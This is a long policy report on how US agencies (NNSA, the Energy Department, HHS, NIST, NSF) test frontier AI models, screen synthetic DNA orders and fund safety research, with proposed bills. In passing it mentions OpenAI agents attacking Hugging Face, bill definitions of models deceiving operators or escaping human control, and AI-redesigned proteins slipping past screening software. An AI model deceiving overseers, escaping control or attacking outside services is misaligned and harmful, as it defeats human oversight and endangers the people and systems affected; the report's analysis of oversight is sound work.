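Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and offered its resources to other leading companies that chose to build similar safeguards. As of early December 2026, no other developer seems to have announced adopting the classifier or building its own version with NNSA. Some may have done so without announcing it, or may rely on broader filters for questions about weapons, but no rule requires them to do either.

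The design would not suit open-weight models such as Kimi K3, because a developer can watch what people ask only when it runs the model on its own servers. For open-weight models, NNSA's tests would be more useful before release, when the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to publish the weights.

The partnership also depends on goodwill, since no law requires either side to continue it. It is unclear whether Trump's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products interrupted NNSA's work, because testing a product is not quite the same as using it. But a dispute over military contracts could easily have ended the government's best-documented nuclear testing arrangement.

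### A bill to make nuclear testing compulsory

In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, proposed the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, which would direct NNSA to set up a testing programme for nuclear risks. Maloy wants the national laboratories to test models before the public can use them. Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill would formalise a team that evaluates these risks.

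The Act would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI in the previous five years. These developers would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information, with protection for their trade secrets. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the laboratories would check whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information, gets round its safeguards, deceives people or behaves unpredictably when the stakes are high. The department would report to Congress within a year and then every year until the programme ended after seven years.

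A spending threshold is easy to apply but would miss a smaller company that built on someone else's work, such as by adapting an open-weight model. Still, this bill is modest and assigns the job to people who can already do it.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much larger programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced on 29 September 2025. The programme would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it, so the threshold might stay in place long after developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

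The Secretary would have 90 days to start the programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone who refused or released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum comes to about $365 million a year, which the largest developers could probably afford, but the bill sets no upper limit.

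The bill makes a model's release conditional on the developer taking part and supplying information, but does not require the model to meet any safety criteria. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report from the department and still release the model lawfully. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as stronger than this, saying it banned release until a model met safety criteria. The bill leaves licensing for later by asking the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days.

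The tests would be broad. They would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include a model escaping human control, deceiving its operators, helping a foreign enemy or endangering critical infrastructure. The definition of losing control covers any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a chatbot ignoring a word limit. The list of incidents also includes serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. The department would also have to draw up options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

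The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had not advanced further by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the bill's sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump was dismissing the urgency of new rules.

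Like the ATOMIC Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, which is very unlikely. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which core ideas could become law. Several of the leading proposals include independent evaluation of frontier models, so Congress will probably return to the question of who should evaluate them.

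### Energy or Commerce

Most rival proposals rely on the Commerce Department or NIST. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license private assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a testing process led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

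In September, Senate negotiators were also considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) noted that Commerce already has AI safety researchers and that the committee chaired by Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, oversees the department. That committee also has the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Committees are usually reluctant to give an important job to a department that another committee oversees, so the bill would face resistance even if everyone agreed that testing should be compulsory.

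The Energy Department can store model weights on classified systems and run large tests on its own supercomputers. Its laboratories employ biologists, chemists and cybersecurity specialists as well as weapons designers, so they could test for several kinds of danger in one place. CAISI has to borrow much of that expertise from other agencies.

But the department's expertise in warheads and its supercomputers would not help it judge whether a model threatens civil liberties or competition between companies. CAISI is already industry's first point of contact and knows how to compare general-purpose models. If the department ran a second, compulsory programme, it would ask the same companies for the same models, unless Congress told the two agencies how to share the work.

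The bill would not solve the money problem either, since it provides no new funds, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed. The same review argued that compulsory disclosure with penalties would amount to regulation in practice and would certainly become formal regulation. That prediction is plausible, since the bill requires the department to recommend a permanent framework, but supporters would see formal regulation as the purpose of the bill. The lack of money is the more serious objection, because with 90 days and no appropriation, the department would have to take scientists from other work.

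Both agencies would be put to better use if CAISI received the model and ran the general tests, while the Energy Department's laboratories ran those that need classified knowledge. The taskforce that CAISI convenes already includes the Energy Department, so Congress could build on it by making access compulsory and paying the laboratories for their time. The plan's weakness is that it relies on CAISI, which lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing most of its reports. If Congress can't give CAISI a secure position, the case for the Energy Department becomes much stronger.

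### A department that also promotes AI

The Energy Department is also one of the government's most enthusiastic users of AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up research by combining AI, supercomputers and the laboratories' data. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, said the aim is to double the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion the country spends each year on research and development, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In its first year, the mission received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects.

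In October 2026, the department awarded $159 million to 12 of the more advanced projects. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists subjects including fusion, rare-earth elements, enzymes and particle accelerators. These are good uses of the laboratories, but none of the 12 projects is about testing frontier models for danger.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and industry partners, including AI companies, have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other contributions (FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November offered at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Industry's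 pledge is more than five times that amount, but it includes tokens valued by the companies that supply them, which are not equivalent to cash.

The laboratories also depend on developers for some tools. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs the Frontier supercomputer, got early access to Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates and improves computer code. An Oak Ridge scientist said AlphaEvolve had cut work that could take months or even years to something like days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for researchers from all three weapons laboratories.

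A department in this position might hesitate to publish a finding that delayed a partner's next model, especially if its own scientists were waiting for that model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that the commission was too easy on the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety to a separate regulator. Most of its other work, including the promotion that Congress wanted to separate from regulation, went to an agency that soon became part of the new Energy Department.

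The comparison is less damaging for nuclear testing. NNSA exists partly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and its staff seem very unlikely to overlook a model that explains how to build one just because its developer had donated computing time. NNSA also has its own administrator, and by law its staff do not take orders from department officials outside NNSA, except the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. Gil runs Genesis from a different part of the department.

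The conflict is much stronger for the broad programme that Hawley and Blumenthal propose. Its testers would have to judge how likely a model was to deceive people or escape control, often from ambiguous evidence. They would answer to an Energy Secretary who also needs Genesis to succeed. The department's heavy use of AI gives it a reason to find faults that would spoil its own research, but less reason to look for dangers to everyone else.

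Moving the job to NIST would reduce this problem but not remove it. NIST joined Genesis in August 2026 through its two AI centers, and part of CAISI's mission is to spread American AI. The bill calls for independent outside assessors with access to classified material, but only "to the extent feasible". Congress could require these assessors and have them report to it directly, so that the Energy Secretary could not set aside a finding about a Genesis partner without Congress knowing.

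## HHS: screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Energy Department controls most of the secrets needed to test an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. No department has that control over biology, because scientists publish most of what they learn and universities teach it. Since a model's safeguards can fail, biosecurity specialists recommend another check when someone tries to turn a design into physical material.

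Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds from a written sequence. Laboratories often order it online from suppliers, though some make it themselves with a benchtop synthesizer. The recommendation is that suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that if the software flags an order, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

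A supplier can refuse an order whether the customer's plan came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Screening therefore appeals to people who worry about AI, because it can still work after a model's safeguards have failed and doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

The White House took over screening policy from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2023, and in November 2026 it gave most of the technical work to NIST. HHS still looks like the natural recipient for recommendations about biological risk, though, because it issued the first federal guidance on screening in 2010.

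### Screening software and AI designs

A gene contains the instructions for making a protein. AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, though it may still function as before. Screening software that compares orders with known threats could miss it.

In a study that *Science* published in October 2025, researchers ran AI-redesigned protein sequences through the kind of screening software that suppliers use, and some got past it, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The test ran entirely on computers, so it did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

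The quick response is encouraging, but the study is a reason to avoid any rule that approves a screening program once and never retests it. As design tools improve, a program that passed last year's test may fail this year's. The software therefore needs continued testing, and that testing needs funding.

Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they write that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because laboratories can now assemble genomes from shorter pieces of DNA. They add that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without more fixes. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They say screening might become less robust than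 they had hoped, in which case they would put their effort elsewhere.

### What HHS controls

HHS includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its scientists can help judge whether a flagged DNA sequence is a real threat or comes from a harmless relative of a dangerous organism. HHS and the Agriculture Department decide who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Their rules also bind private laboratories and cover some genetic material, but only for agents on an official list.

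Grants give HHS wider influence. On 28 July 2026, NIH announced a government-wide policy that bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Some of this research may still qualify for funding after extra review. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. Institutions that take NIH money must also monitor certain research that the government does not fund.

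A company that takes no federal money can ignore these funding conditions. HHS cannot make an AI developer change a model or submit it for testing, and it has no general power to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. It can tell the researchers it funds to buy from suppliers that screen, which gives suppliers that want their business a reason to do so.

### From advice to a condition on grants

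HHS's preparedness office, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), led the early work. It published draft guidance in November 2009, received 22 responses and issued the final version in October 2010, according to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The guidance was voluntary, but the industry based its own standards on it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that HHS completed a revised version in 2023. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes the current guidance, which also asks makers of benchtop synthesizers to identify dangerous sequences before the machine produces them.

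President Biden's AI order of October 2023 moved the lead on screening to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). According to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*, OSTP would write a screening framework, and agencies that fund life sciences would require compliance as a condition of funding. OSTP had 180 days and published the framework on 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline. Suppliers attested that they followed it, and researchers with federal grants had to buy from a supplier that did.

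The condition was due to apply from 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

Researchers buying synthetic DNA that summer could reasonably have wondered whether the funding requirement still applied. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the framework was still on ASPR's website in May, even though Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, however, treats the new order as having cancelled the requirement.

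Proposals for the replacement arrived early. In June 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which brings together universities and companies, asked OSTP to require an outside assessment of suppliers' screening by January 2026 (Mackelprang, 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*). The AI Action Plan took a similar line in July. Its biosecurity section called for three things:

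- Institutions with federal research money should use only suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and the government should enforce this instead of accepting suppliers' word.
- OSTP should bring government and industry together to find a way for suppliers to share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.
- CAISI should work with national security agencies and research institutions to build and update tests of AI models.

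The plan set no deadlines for these items and did not name HHS in any of them.

OSTP's deadline passed on 3 August 2025. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. In July, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether OSTP had finished either the framework or the separate policy the order required on dangerous pathogen research, according to Legis1 (2026). The pathogen policy appeared later that month, more than ten months late.

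The 2024 framework's stricter standard was still due on 13 October 2026. It would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance before the deadline but had not published it by 2 October (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

| Step | Lead agency | Deadline | Met? |
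|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance, October 2010 | HHS | None | No deadline to meet |
| Revised guidance, 2023 | HHS | None | No deadline to meet |
| Framework tied to research money | OSTP | 27 April 2024, a Saturday | Nearly; published on Monday 29 April |
| Grant conditions based on the framework | Each funding agency, including NIH | 26 April 2025 | At least in part, but Trump ordered a replacement nine days later |
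| Replacement under Executive Order 14292 | OSTP | 3 August 2025 | No; published on 5 November 2026 |
| Biosecurity items in the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | OSTP for data sharing; CAISI for model tests; nobody named for the purchasing rule | None | The November 2026 policy covers the purchasing rule |
| Full operation of the new policy | NIST for standards and tests; funding agencies for grant conditions | October 2027 | Not yet due |

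### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months late. Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA, both made of units called nucleotides. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* how the system should work once it is fully in force.

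A university biologist with a federal grant will have to buy synthetic DNA from a certified "Adherent Supplier". The supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a program that NIST has verified. It must also verify the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. If the biologist buys a benchtop synthesizer instead, the machine may run only jobs that a verified program has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

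NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test suppliers and their screening software by trying to get such sequences past them. This is the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied heavily on suppliers to vouch for their own screening. The software will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier could not hide a suspicious order to protect a good customer.

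An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements about compliance could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties make HHS important to medical schools that depend on NIH grants, even though NIST does the testing.

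NIST is a sensible choice because the main question is whether screening software catches what it should. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* shows that NIST already had a programme on the subject. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a story in Science, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but noted that NIST has a lot to do in very little time and may not get the money. If NIST has not verified enough programs by October 2027, federal agencies will have to postpone the rule or leave researchers with few places to buy DNA.

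Other experts Wang quoted liked the policy but saw gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the exemption for sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides, since short pieces can be joined. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy covers only new ones and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back the rest. She also noted that people can modify DNA without ordering any, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

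The largest gap, which HHS has always faced, is that a start-up funded only by private investment can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and the White House hopes they will. But NTI pointed out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Closing this gap requires an act of Congress.

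### Bills that would cover every supplier

Earlier proposals relied on HHS. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, as introduced in 2023, would have required HHS to write binding screening rules. The main bills of 2026 assign the work to the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would be in charge | Would screening be compulsory? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act | HHS, in the 2023 version | Yes | Not enacted |
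| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Commerce, with NIST | Yes | Introduced in the Senate in January 2026 |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | NIST | No; it supports voluntary standards | Passed by the House in 2026 |

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. 3741. The bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill's text (U.S. Congress) would give the Secretary a year to write the rules.

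H.R. 3029 would require much less of companies. NIST would do research to improve screening and help develop best practices and technical standards. The House debated the bill on 20 July (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026) and passed it. The House Science Committee, which is behind the bill, promotes it in *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". That explains the choice of NIST, which sets standards but cannot enforce them. The bill would give NIST's existing work a firmer legal basis, but suppliers that screen nothing today would not have to start.

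Another bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). NTI wants Congress to combine it with S. 3741. The Commerce Department would then write rules for every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, and NIST would test the screening software, including against AI-designed sequences. These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends, and NTI is aiming for a combined law early in the next one.

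There are good reasons to choose Commerce. A compulsory rule has to bind sellers regardless of who funds the buyer, and Commerce, which includes NIST, already controls exports of some synthesizers and of certain pathogens' genetic material. HHS knows more about the organisms and already runs binding rules on who may possess them, but it has less experience regulating sales of non-medical industrial products.

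Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 3029 guarantees HHS a part in this work, which is a weakness in both. Under S. 3741, the Commerce Secretary coordinates with other agencies the Secretary "considers appropriate", and H.R. 3029 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives NIST's director similar discretion. Commerce would probably consult HHS anyway, but requiring it to get HHS's advice on which sequences are dangerous would add little burden and would protect the list from a future Commerce Secretary on bad terms with HHS.

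The industry is unusually supportive of regulation. Several major American suppliers have endorsed a rule for the whole market. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, argued that suppliers that skip screening may win orders away from those that screen. Companies that already screen would therefore benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on their rivals. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials also published an open letter supporting compulsory screening (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)).

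One risk that Hopkins (2026) identifies in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. NIST's attempts to get dangerous sequences past suppliers are a partial safeguard, since lobbying can't improve a supplier's detection rate. Hopkins also expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers, because those that want to sell in the United States would have to screen. Without a federal law, states may write their own. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements, which Gammack fears would start a patchwork of state laws.

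### Checking what developers claim about biology

Screening DNA orders addresses the danger after a model has answered. Someone also has to judge how much the model's answers help, and the most detailed public claims about that usually come from developers. No federal agency is required to verify those claims, since the NSA's classified test covers only hacking and CAISI's tests are voluntary.

HHS and CAISI do not seem to have published an agreement dividing this work, of the kind NIST signed with the Energy Department's Office of Science. The visible link between them is CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, which included NIH from the start. But outsiders cannot tell how often NIH scientists help judge a model's answers, or whether they have ever disputed a developer's claim.

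Even with full access, testers would struggle to measure whether a model helps a person at a laboratory bench, which matters most. Hong and colleagues tried to measure this directly in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks with either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the main series.

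The result is evidence against the most alarming claims about those models, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND later examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They took this to mean that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This makes the trial less reassuring about future models, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can give novices hands-on practice. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published.

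A trial like this could not fit into a 30-day review before release. The laboratory work alone took much of the summer of 2025, and developers had newer models by the time the results appeared. Agencies could instead use trials to learn which quick tests predict real laboratory performance, then run those tests on each new model. NIH could pay for the trials and supply the biologists, while CAISI kept the relationship with developers and ran the quick tests. NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift would be a sensible place to describe the method, but HHS would need a clear assignment and money to make it routine.

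Britain has created a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to speed up medical research and try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The government's contribution alone is many times CAISI's annual budget, though it presumably covers several years. The companies' funding could make it harder for the lab to challenge their claims about their own models.

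## The NSF and other funders: paying for safety research

A funder can start safety research years before anyone writes a rule. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory, volunteers and money to measure how much language models help a novice biologist, but they didn't need a new law. A rule may even depend on such research, because a regulator can't sensibly require a safety test that nobody has invented. When CAISI and UK AISI had a week to assess Kimi K3's hacking ability, one of the two tests they used came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

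Research money also pays to train people. The NSF sends about 80% of its research and education money to colleges and universities, and it expected to support about 40,200 graduate students in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Some of those students will later work for CAISI or for a developer's safety team. But a funder can't make companies use the results of the research it funds.

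### From the call to the results

The NSF's clearest attempt to pay for AI safety was a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A learning-enabled system is any system with a part that learned from data, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. The NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money. The first round, as NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) sets out, followed the usual steps of a federal research grant:

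1. The NSF published the call on 27 February 2023, when ChatGPT was three months old. Universities and some nonprofits had until 26 May to apply.
2. Each team wrote up to 15 pages. It had to explain in plain English what safety meant for its system, under what conditions the system would stay safe and how the team would check.
3. An NSF programme officer reviewed each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts. They considered its scientific merit and its benefit to society as well as the safety plan.
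4. The officer recommended proposals to a division director, who made the decision. The NSF tries to finish this within six months of the deadline, and it announced the first awards after about five.
5. The winners send the NSF a report every year and publish a summary of their results at the end.

A team could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if it also experimented on a real system. A three-year project from the first round would finish around the end of 2026, almost four years after the call for proposals.

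According to Granted, a company that helps people apply for grants, the NSF cut the minimum number of outside reviewers per proposal from three to two in December 2025, and its own staff may write one of those two reviews. This should speed up decisions, but it makes each one depend more on one or two people's opinions.

### What the programme paid for

The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds and make about nine awards in each. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Its staff could watch the review and read the reviewers' anonymised comments, but the NSF made every decision. The NSF also barred the staff of both partners from taking part in any proposal.

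In the first round the NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or the mathematics of controlling them. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then repair the software. Only two projects were plainly about generative AI. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended, and a team at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to check and enforce limits on what a model generates.

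The call was broader than this. It invited work on reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, and it listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which is close to what many researchers fear from frontier models. But it also required precise evidence that a whole system is safe. Such evidence is much easier to produce for a small robot, whose failures are clear-cut events like hitting a wall, than for a chatbot that people can ask about anything. This requirement probably had a large effect on which projects received awards.

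The second deadline was in January 2024, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. There was no third call, so the programme seems to have ended on schedule. Some of its grants are still running. GrantEngine, a site that collects award records, lists one that runs until July 2027, for a project that tests its methods on small autonomous cars.

The NSF had said it would consider the programme a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe in unpredictable conditions and back this up with rigorous evidence. OpenAI could not have done that for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. That was a lot to expect from a $20 million programme, though, and its methods may still prove useful for cars and power grids.

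### Computing for researchers, but not frontier models

Many university researchers can't afford the computing that AI experiments need. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives them some. It connects researchers with computers, data and models from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft.

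On 1 September 2026, the NSF announced an operations center to turn the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot into a lasting service, which Government Executive (2026) called a permanent part of the NSF's AI research infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to SDSC (2026). Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that a five-year, $35 million agreement funds the center.

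That comes to $7 million a year, and it pays for operations such as the website, training and coordination. The partners contribute most of the computing. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full NAIRR would cost about $2.6 billion over six years.

Whether NAIRR gives enough access depends on the experiment. A researcher with credits for a commercial model can send it thousands of prompts and record how often it follows malicious instructions. Studying why it follows them usually requires examining the model's weights, which the leading American developers don't release. Researchers can run open-weight models on NAIRR's computers instead, but CAISI judged one of these, DeepSeek V4, to be about eight months behind the American frontier. Studying open-weight models can still reveal a lot about closed ones, since models from different companies work in similar ways.

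NAIRR can't provide the unreleased models, or the versions with reduced safeguards, that developers lend to CAISI. Companies' terms of use may also forbid the attacks that safety researchers want to try. More computing power would not solve either problem. The NSF, which organises NAIRR, could ask the programme's private partners to give a few approved teams supervised access, but the partners could refuse.

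### The NSF's budget and staff

President Trump has asked Congress two years in a row to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused the first time. The table shows the NSF's regular budget in millions of dollars, excluding a separate $900 million request to build an Antarctic icebreaker.

| | 2025 plan | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 8,826 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 3,963 |
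| Staff and running costs | 448 | 355 | 355 | 360 |

Congress protected the NSF's research money in 2026 but cut its budget for staff and running costs by the full 21% the administration requested. That budget also covers support services, so jobs won't necessarily fall by 21%. Still, the NSF has to award nearly as much money as before with a much smaller budget for the staff who award it. According to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, it has also abolished the 37 divisions that ran its research fields and removed scientists on loan from universities from supervisory jobs.

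The 2027 request would cut AI spending by 32%, from $965 million to $655 million. That is a smaller cut than the whole agency faces, but the computing directorate, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, would lose 63% of its funding. The NSF would make 2,100 research grants instead of 5,800, although each would be 14% larger on average (Zhang 2026, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*). An applicant's chance of success would fall from 18% to 7%. At those odds, a specialist in another field might reasonably decide that a first proposal on AI safety was not worth the effort.

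Congress will probably refuse the proposed cuts again. A House panel approved $7 billion for the NSF in April (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*), and the Senate's version has $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). As of early December, the two chambers had not agreed, and the government was running on a temporary measure that expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

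An appropriation does not guarantee grants either. In fiscal year 2026 the NSF expected to make about 6,100 new awards, 46% fewer than its average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest in more than 40 years. One reason, according to Wen (2026) in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, is that about $1 billion of the budget went into a central account that ordinary programmes could not use. An anonymous employee said most of that money was for Grand Research Challenges, a project in fields such as advanced materials and AI.

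The other reason is that the NSF now usually pays for a whole grant at the start. A three-year grant of $900,000 used to take $300,000 from each year's budget and now takes all $900,000 from the first year's. The strain on the budget should ease once the NSF has paid off its older grants. Paying upfront also protects a project from later budget cuts, but it protects less against cancellation, since the government terminated more than 1,700 NSF grants in spring 2025.

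The White House also wants political appointees to check that research grants advance the President's policy priorities. Galileo's *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base* describes the budget office's proposal, which is due to take effect on 1 October 2026. Safety research might pass this check because the AI Action Plan called for work on interpretability (how models work inside), control and robustness, but a study of how a favoured company's product harms people might not.

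### Other people's money

The Action Plan chose the Defense Department's DARPA to lead that work, with help from CAISI and the NSF, but set no sum or deadline. Unlike the NSF, DARPA has programme managers who choose a problem, set milestones and can drop a team that misses them. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. The seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. A contest suits this kind of problem because judges can easily tell whether an entry works. It would be harder to judge whether a model was hiding its intentions.

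UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. Scientists outside the UK, including Americans, can apply. Grants range from about £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing resources. The fund began with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 it had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects.

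Coefficient Giving can move faster than any of these public bodies. In February 2025, under its old name, it offered about $40 million for technical safety research, twice the planned total for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Applicants began with a description of about 300 words, and the foundation aimed to reply within two weeks. It can also fund research on subjects that a government avoids. But a few people decide what it supports, and they don't have to explain a rejection to Congress or anyone else.

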